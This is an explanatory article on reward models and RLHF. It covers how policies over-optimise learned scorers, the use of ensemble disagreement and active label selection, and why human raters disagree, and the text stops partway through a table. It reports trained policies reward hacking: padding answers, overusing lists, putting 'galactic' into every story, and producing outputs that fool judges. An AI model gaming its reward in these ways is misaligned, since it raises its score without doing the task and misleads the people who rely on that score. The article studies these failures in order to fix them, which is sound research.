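# Hardening reward models with adversarially collected data

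## Reward models, how training exploits them, and the loop meant to fix them

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much a person would like that response. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and costly. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm samples many responses from a language model and makes the rewarded ones more likely. Every sample must be scored, and no team of annotators can keep up. So developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model on them, and use it to score every response after that. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

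In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks as the standard source of reward today. Nobody can write such a check for a counselling reply or a short story, so developers still depend on learned scorers for these tasks. These scorers are either reward models or judges, which are language models prompted or trained to give a verdict. A learned scorer makes mistakes, and a policy trained on its scores drifts towards those mistakes. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score in ways that do not improve, or that damage, the quality the score stands for. One remedy is to search for the mistakes, label them, retrain the scorer on them, and repeat.

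### Learning a score from pairs

A reward model starts out as an ordinary pretrained language model. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train the model on preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

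P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The formula converts this gap of 1 into a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The training loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's choice. The loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, if the annotator chose B and the model therefore ranked the pair incorrectly. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all pairs.

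The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The formula also determines how strongly training on each pair pushes the model to change the gap. This push equals one minus the probability the model assigns to the annotator's choice, which is 0.27 for the correctly ordered pair above and 0.73 for the reversed one. Once the model separates a pair correctly by five points, the push is below 0.01. A reward model therefore learns very little from even a large number of easy pairs, which is the mathematical reason to collect hard ones.

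Disagreement between annotators also limits the quality of the labels. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, so another annotator would have reversed a good share of the labels in any preference dataset.

### Training the policy on the score

With the reward model fixed, the policy trains on its score minus a penalty:

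reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the probability that the current policy gives to the response, and π₀ the probability that the initial policy gave it. The average of the logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If training has made a response 100 times more likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. The shift increases the penalized reward only if the score rises by more than the penalty.

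The penalty exists because the reward model learned from responses that an earlier policy wrote. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) explain in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that optimisation moves the policy away from those responses, so the reward model has to score text that is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in its training data. But the penalty applies to all movement, whether the responses are getting better or worse.

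Many current systems use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of judges used as the only reward, observes that training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. GRPO then reinforces the flaw more strongly on hard prompts, where honest attempts mostly fail and the group average is lower. In a group of sixteen responses, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise, a trick that passes scores 0.25 above the average on an easy prompt where twelve responses pass. On a hard prompt where only the trick passes, it scores 0.94 above the average.

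The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no training: draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Using the natural logarithm, this is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this pressure affects quality. Human labels would have been too expensive, because every stage of optimisation produces new responses to label. The three OpenAI researchers instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, optimised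 a policy against one of them, and scored the results with the gold model.

The small model's score kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and fell. The falling stretch is over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence and setting the gold score of the initial policy to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

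reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α governs the early rise and β the later fall (this β is not the penalty weight above). The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the gold score is back to zero, its value before optimisation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak lies at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking from more makes the choice worse on average. The reinforcement learning curve bends more slowly, peaking at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returning to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

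These formulas were fitted to data rather than derived, but Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they ran n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller β, so the gold score began to fall later. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty acted like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up with open models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs. In their experiments, a heavy KL penalty could remove over-optimisation of a single reward model, but it significantly reduced final performance.

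The fall in quality requires errors in the reward model that get worse as training changes the policy. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random error alone would not cause a fall. If a score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores would partly mean choosing lucky ones, so quality would rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. If the variance of the noise were a third of the variance of quality, three quarters of every point gained would be real improvement.

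One prompt from their experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten responses, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Of 100 responses, the small model's favorite was a sentence about a tornado stirring up sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and the small model's top choice out of 30,000 was a remark about potholes and water damage that got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the right answer's. Gao and colleagues concede that their set-up captures only the gap between a small reward model and its labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want.

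*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and called a substitute reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a substitute that doesn't rank policies exactly as the true reward does is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. A bad policy with a high score therefore practically always exists, though training may not find it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against expecting the same rise and fall everywhere. A reward model that is off by a constant still ranks responses perfectly and does no harm, while other kinds of error can produce an immediate decline or none. The pattern can also appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward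 Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs well, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward.

The 2022 experiments used models of the GPT-3 generation, but the same pattern appears with newer models. Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps against a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences, and a second copy against a reward model for short stories. Both reward scores kept rising. However, the counselling policy's score on an outside benchmark of counselling conversations peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the story policy's score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The responses had changed in ways the reward models rewarded. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually opened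 with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Judges in place of reward models

A scalar reward model outputs a number in one pass, while a judge writes text from which the training code extracts a verdict. Judges are also called generative reward models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats, which are scoring a single response, choosing between two, and scoring a response with a reference answer provided. A judge can work from instructions, with no preference data, and can reason before it decides.

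Reasoning makes reward models more accurate but takes more computation. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter model to judge with and without reasoning first. On RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and misleading style, it scored 80.3 when it had to choose with its first word and 88.2 when it reasoned first, which typically took hundreds of extra words. More training data can make up much of that difference. The best scalar model of the same size in their comparison, trained on a far larger set of annotations, came within about a point of their system's average over three benchmarks.

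However, accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to what happens in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, repeated the gold-reward design with judges of stories. At every size tested, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs more often than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the immediate judge reached a higher peak gold rating. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501 by step 460. One judge also trained a better policy at an intermediate stage, when its accuracy was 79.2%, than at a later stage, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

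The ranking of reasoning and non-reasoning judges is uncertain. The gold judge was a non-reasoning judge, and when a different model compared the best outputs from both sides, the non-reasoning side won 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. The gap between a judge's test accuracy and its value in training is better supported, since several earlier studies of reward models also found it. Reasoning does not make a judge safe either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that other work from the same year found non-reasoning judges easy to hack, and found that policies trained by reasoning judges did well partly by producing outputs that also fooled the gold judge.

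### The loop

The remedy has four stages, and one pass through them is called a round. In the search stage, an adversary, which can be a person or a model, looks for responses that the scorer misjudges. The policy's latest outputs are an obvious place to start, because training has already pushed them towards the scorer's weak points. Next, someone labels these responses, usually as preference pairs with the overrated response marked as rejected. The developers then retrain the scorer on the old and new pairs together. Finally, they test it by attacking it again, or by training a fresh policy on it and checking quality with an independent measure.

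The idea goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Its running example is a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed "adversarial reward functions" among ten possible remedies for reward hacking. In the usual arrangement, they argued, a capable learner probes a fixed reward function that cannot respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that searches for situations that count as high reward but that a human labels as low. They added that the checking agent has to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

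They did not build the loop they proposed in 2016. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that better reward models could in principle cure this kind of gaming, but said that whether they could do so in practice was "arguably one of the biggest open questions" about the whole approach. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues did build a loop of this kind in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), using disagreement between two reward models to guide the search. They point out that the 2016 version would have needed expensive human labelling throughout.

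Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to predict the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model. They predicted that the final gold score would rise by βd log k, so sixteen rounds would gain twice as much as four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, and it leaves any loss from plain noise unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test the prediction. Wolf and colleagues later ran four rounds and found that the gains shrank and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

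A similar logarithm limits the benefit of more data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved that in a simplified model the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds log M, allowing more divergence no longer raises that gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, closely matched the predicted dependence on M. But the proof assumes that whoever picks the comparisons knows nothing about the rewards, and the experiments added prompts in a fixed order. The loop picks its comparisons by looking for the scorer's errors, a kind of adaptive collection that Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

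## Finding weak spots through disagreement between models

The search stage has to find unlabelled responses that the reward model misjudges. An easy way to look for them is to train several reward models and compare their scores. If two models give the same response very different scores, at least one of them is wrong, and this can be detected without human judgement.

### Why the models differ

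A reward model's new output layer starts from random numbers, and the training pairs arrive in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks even if they use the same pairs. Developers can make the networks differ more by training each one on a different random sample of the pairs.

Reward models trained on the same preference data learn to order familiar pairs about equally well, but the data constrain their scores only for responses like those in the dataset. Suppose the better answers in a dataset are usually both longer and better sourced. One model may rely mostly on length and another mostly on sources. The two models agree except on responses that break this pattern, such as long answers with no sources. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification.

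In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much similarly trained reward models disagree. They pretrained five language models with different seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out pairs of Reddit summaries, the 25 largest models had similar accuracy, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when each model scored 64 new summaries, two models from different pretraining runs gave the top score to the same one only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models that shared a pretraining run.

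Scores also differed between reward models. Picking the best of 64 responses raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 under the reward model used for picking, but only to 2.35 under models from other pretraining runs, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared. Reinforcement learning widened this gap, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### A worked example

The usual measure of ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores that k reward models give to the same response:

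s(x, y) = √[ (1/k) Σ (rᵢ(x, y) − r̄(x, y))² ]

Here rᵢ is the score from model i and r̄ is the average over all k models. The formula works only if scores are comparable across models. The training loss depends only on the gap between paired scores, so one model could score every response to a prompt ten points higher than the others do, and this offset would register as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided the problem by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

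For example, three reward models might score three responses to one prompt. Response A is decent, B is odd, and C is bad but happens to have features that all three models reward.

| Response | Scores | Mean | Disagreement | Lowest score | Mean minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| B | 2.4, 0.2, −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.34 | −0.8 | −0.74 |
| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 1.92 |

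The first model ranks B highest, so training a policy on that model alone would push it towards responses like B. Comparing its scores with those of the other two models reveals the problem, because the disagreement on B is sixteen times that on A. But the disagreement on C is exactly the same as on A, so the spread of the scores can't distinguish a good response that all the models score correctly from a bad one that they all overrate.

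When choosing what to label, developers look for responses on which the reward models disagree strongly, because a label there shows which models are wrong. When training a policy, they instead lower the reward for such responses so that the policy avoids them.

### Choosing what to label

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training a committee of learners on the same data, then asking about the example on which they disagree most. One of its two test cases was the high-low game, where a learner locates a hidden threshold on a line by asking whether chosen points lie above or below it. After n random questions, the range that could still contain the threshold is roughly proportional to 1/n, so narrowing it a millionfold takes about a million questions. A learner that halves the range each time needs twenty. Committee members disagree only about points between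 their guesses, which all lie inside the remaining range, so each question narrows it further.

In both test cases, the committee's error fell exponentially with the number of questions. With random examples, it fell more slowly, as a power law. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that two members are enough for the exponential drop, as long as each question yields at least some fixed positive amount of information. That condition is hard to meet with human preferences because two annotators often disagree about which response is better, whereas the answers in the high-low game are always right.

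*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reward models. Its policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games, and people compared video clips of one to two seconds. An ensemble of reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, predicted which clip a person would prefer. The system then sent people the pairs for which these predictions varied most. Throughout training, the clips came from the current policy and the reward model kept learning from the new answers. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training prevented the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. But they called the selection rule a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks.

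This rule measures disagreement about pairs, not single responses, and the table shows which pairs it selects. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the three models give probabilities of 20%, 71% and 85% that a person prefers A to B, so the rule would send this pair for labelling. For A against C, all three models give 27%, so the rule would never pick that pair, although labelling it would help the models most. A person would choose A, and the label would push all three models to correct the gap with a strength of 0.73.

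Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran the first careful test on text. They fine-tuned an ensemble from a single pretrained model with 417 million parameters and used it to choose 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 pairs of summaries. At each step, they drew sixteen pairs at random and obtained the label for the one with the highest variance across the ensemble. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs.

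To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate the ensemble's error on every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. They suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. They also tried a simpler rule, choosing the pairs that the model rated closest to 50–50, and it did no better. A prediction near 50% can mean that the model lacks data, but it can also mean that people disagree about the pair, in which case another label adds little.

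Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train only one network. They track uncertainty along a few directions in its parameter space and sample as many slightly different reward models as they need. On simulated control tasks, this method needed no more comparisons than an ensemble and ran much faster. They didn't test it on language models.

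### Penalising uncertain responses

The second use changes the reward that the policy trains on. There are three common rules for combining k scores:

mean: R = r̄

worst case: R = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

mean minus deviation: R = r̄ − λs

The weight λ sets how strongly disagreement lowers the reward. In the example, all three rules drop B to last place and leave C first.

Coste and colleagues tested these rules in their gold-reward experiments, using the variance s² in place of s. Each ensemble had five reward models, which started from the same pretrained model, trained on the same preference pairs and differed only in their seeds. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, using an ensemble to choose responses raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, the improvement reached about 75%. The worst-case and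 variance rules showed no over-optimisation in either condition, while the plain mean over-optimised with noisy labels.

The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation.

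Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference labels. They compared five-member ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs. Each method picked summaries from 64 candidates, and a larger reward model compared the picks with the starting policy's output. It preferred the picks 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the fine-tuning-seed ensemble and 90.0% with the separately pretrained ensemble. This fits Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining, but few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times to build a reward model.

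The cautious rules helped little in these experiments. With separately pretrained members, subtracting the standard deviation gave 89.5% and the worst-case rule 88.3%, both slightly below the plain mean. The cautious rules did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on the summary task. They plausibly helped more in Coste and colleagues' experiments because small models trained on randomly corrupted labels make large individual errors, the kind that disagreement can detect.

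In reinforcement learning, even the best ensembles could fail to prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues used their smallest reward models to train policies to write helpful replies, then scored the policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. When they halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025, the score of a policy trained on a single reward model fell from 1.03 to −0.35. The score of a policy trained on the mean of five separately pretrained models fell only from 1.75 to 1.22. A separate judge not trained on the preference data found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same labels can share the mistakes it should detect.

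### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for real examples of response C. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies contained them. Summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries that left out the numbers. Policies trained on the individual members drifted in the same direction, so the members disagreed too little for a penalty on disagreement to have much effect.

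Ensemble members share errors for two reasons. They learn from the same annotators, so they pick up the same biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries. They also extrapolate in similar ways. Earlier work on ensembles, cited by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that disagreement is a good guide to uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but understates it far from the training data, which is where optimisation moves the policy's responses.

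A bigger ensemble can't remove errors that all its members share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 1. A single model's error has variance 2. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.2 and averaging a hundred to 1.01, but it can't fall below 1. The spread of the scores reflects only the individual part, so the measured disagreement would be the same even if the shared error were ten times as large. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the corresponding result for policies. As the ensemble grows, the trained policy converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, so any bias in that average carries over to the policy.

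### Does it beat choosing at random?

If disagreement between models misses the errors they share and is only loosely correlated with their other errors, a developer might do as well by labelling randomly chosen pairs. Several studies from 2026 compare the two approaches, and their results seem to conflict.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest improvement over random choice. For every prompt, 30 open models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of a shared, frozen language model estimated the quality of each response and how uncertain that estimate was. A selection rule then picked two responses, an LLM judge labelled them, and the ensemble trained on the new labels before the next batch. At the end, the team trained a new 8-billion-parameter reward model and a new policy on the dataset collected with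 each selection rule. They trained the policy directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

The table shows gains over the starting model, measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model and on the average of four benchmarks for the policy. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 in the first column and 0.008 in the second as noise.

| How the rule picks two responses | Reward model | Policy |
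|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two that are both likely to be best (DTS) | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Best against worst after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | +0.318 | +0.111 |

InfoMax is the closest of these rules to query by committee. Its reward model was not measurably better than the random one, and its policy was clearly worse. The successful rules mainly select for a large difference in quality and rely less on uncertainty. MaxMin doesn't use uncertainty and did about as well, though it needs a judgement on all 30 responses instead of two. The main benefit of DeltaUCB and DRTS therefore seems to be that they find a strong and a weak response with far fewer judgements. Policies trained on 5,000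 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original dataset.

These rules can still miss the comparison between A and C. With uncertainty bands of one standard deviation, InfoMax would pick A and B from the earlier example, and DeltaUCB would pick C and B.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO, sampling new responses from the current policy at every step. Their selection rule kept the prompts on which the policy's outputs varied most, then chose the response pairs with the largest gap in the reward implied by the policy's own probabilities. Across tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following, with judges ranging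 from a small reward model to GPT-5, this rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs. It also made each round of selection and training take about twenty times as long.

The rule did help in one unstable setting. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs with the weakest judge, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 12.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 14.1 between runs, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average drop was 0.4 points. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule can stabilize training that is prone to collapse but rarely helps enough to justify the extra work. They tested only this rule, which does not use ensemble disagreement.

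The theoretical case for active selection is stronger. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) represent each pair by a vector z describing the difference between its two responses, and assume that the true score gap is a weighted sum of z's entries. The goal is to learn which response is better in every pair of a fixed pool, using as few labels as possible. After each label, the algorithm updates each pair's estimated gap g and margin of error D. Standard methods label the pair with the largest D, which Zhao and Jun point out wastes labels. For example, these methods would choose a pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of 2, where the better response is already clear, over a pair with a gap of 0.2 and a margin of 0.5, where it is not. Zhao and Jun's rule picks the pair with the largest D − |g|, which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

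They prove that their rule can save many labels. Suppose a pool has d unrelated pairs, all with a true gap of 1 except for one with a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, labelling by width alone needs d/ε² labels, while their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε at 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. They also give a guarantee for a second, more elaborate algorithm. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, but this one depends on the particular pool, so a pool of clear-cut pairs needs few labels. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, its leading term is about 1.2 times the minimum that any method needs if no true score gap exceeds 2, and about 19 times the minimum if gaps reach 5.

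In experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the simpler rule produced more accurate reward models than random choice and four other selection methods. Those models also tended to pick better responses out of eight, although some of the confidence intervals for the improvement included zero. The experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, which makes the margin of error easy to calculate. No comparably reliable formula exists when the whole network is trained, as it usually is for a reward model, and Gleave and Irving's weak correlations show that an ensemble's estimate can be a poor substitute.

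Zhao and Jun's rule favors near-ties, while Melikidze and colleagues recommend pairs with a large gap. The Bradley–Terry model gives some support to both. In that model, the information one label provides about the weights is p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where p is the probability of the more likely label and z is the difference between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) favors ties, since it is 0.25 for a tie and about 0.05 when p is 95%. But the information also grows with the square of z, so a pair with p at 95% provides more information than a tie if its responses differ three times as much. A pool written by 30 models contains many such pairs. Choosing large gaps also reduces labeling mistakes, because the judge is most likely to err when two responses are almost equally good.

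The source of the responses probably explains much of the remaining conflict. Oh and colleagues' rule also favors large gaps, but all of its candidates came from one policy, whose responses to a prompt tend to resemble each other, so there was less to gain by choosing among them. A loop that collects the current policy's outputs is more like this setup than like a pool of responses from 30 models. However, none of these studies selected from responses that an adversary had found, and Bukharin and colleagues report that the correlation between disagreement and quality is only −0.05 on ordinary responses but −0.70 on adversarial ones. The studies also provide little evidence about resistance to reward hacking. Zhao and Jun's best-of-eight test applies only 1.2 nats of optimisation, and Melikidze and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models.

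*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) spends part of the labelling budget on questions where the model's answers agree. The system samples several answers to each question from one model and measures how often the final answers match. Some labels go to the questions with the least consistent answers. Others go to questions with consistent answers whose internal representations lie far from those of questions the model has already answered correctly, since a confident mistake is more likely there. After four rounds on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 43.6%, compared with 34.6% for random selection and 39.4% for a rule much like the one Oh and colleagues tested. The system also trained on its own unchecked labels and on new questions it had generated, so the extra gain may not come from how it divided the budget. On competition mathematics, it trailed random selection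 after the first round, at 8.5% against 11.4%.

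## What disagreement between human raters shows

All of the selection methods above end by asking someone for a label. Five people labeling the same pair will often disagree, and what the developer should do depends on why. A careless vote calls for a new label, an ambiguous prompt needs rewriting, and a question too hard for the raters needs an expert. But if the raters understood the responses equally well and wanted different things, more labels won't resolve the disagreement, and the split is the most accurate record of what people prefer.

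### Why raters split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that included each rater's individual votes. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair contested if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs are contested. The original release of HelpSteer2 had excluded samples with high disagreement.

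Zhang and colleagues read a sample of contested pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
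| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, broken output, mistakes | 14% | 24% |

In a typical disagreement about length, raters compared a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described such a server, and the other showed a command prompt awaiting input.

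Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotation errors. Their evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because they inferred the causes by reading the pairs afterwards. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a careless vote can look like a difference in taste. Asking the same rater twice would help separate errors from preferences. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study that did this with pathologists, who repeated their own diagnosis of borderline biopsies only 53% of the time.

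Agreement figures also need to be corrected for chance. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that the paper behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, reported 72–77% agreement between raters without this correction. If raters would agree 50% of the time by guessing, 75% is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a corrected scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

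### Scorers that treat contested pairs as settled

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores reflect these splits. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings directly. On held-out pairs, its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most raters called a tie. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average difference was 1.34, much closer to the average when they agreed.

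They also measured how well a small score gap identifies a contested pair. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller score gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Every ordinary reward model they tested, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice did not help.

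LLM judges were no better at recognizing disagreement. With a widely used judging prompt, the judge declared a winner in 73.1% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters agreed and in 76.0% of the most strongly contested ones. When raters split between a compliant response and a refusal, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For ambiguous prompts, it scored responses that covered several readings 8.48 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.94. A policy trained on this judge would learn to stop asking for clarification, although many users would prefer that it asked.

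The labels also depend on whom the developer hires. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups of raters in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair of responses. The two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the raters within each group agreed, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Three open-weight judge models agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The six models in the dataset ranked the same under either group's labels, because the reversals largely cancelled out in the averages. A reward model may not benefit from this cancellation because it learns from individual pairs, but Jha did not train one.

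### The mathematics of a three-to-two vote

Suppose three of five raters prefer response A to response B. Let g be the score gap in favour of A. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L = ln(1 + e^(−g))

This loss keeps falling as g grows, so training never has a reason to stop widening the gap. If the developer keeps the 60% share as a soft label, the loss becomes

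L = 0.6 ln(1 + e^(−g)) + 0.4 ln(1 + e^g)

The slope of the loss with respect to g is the predicted probability of A minus 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly 60%. This happens at g = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

| Score gap g | Predicted share for A | Loss, majority label | Loss, 60% label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
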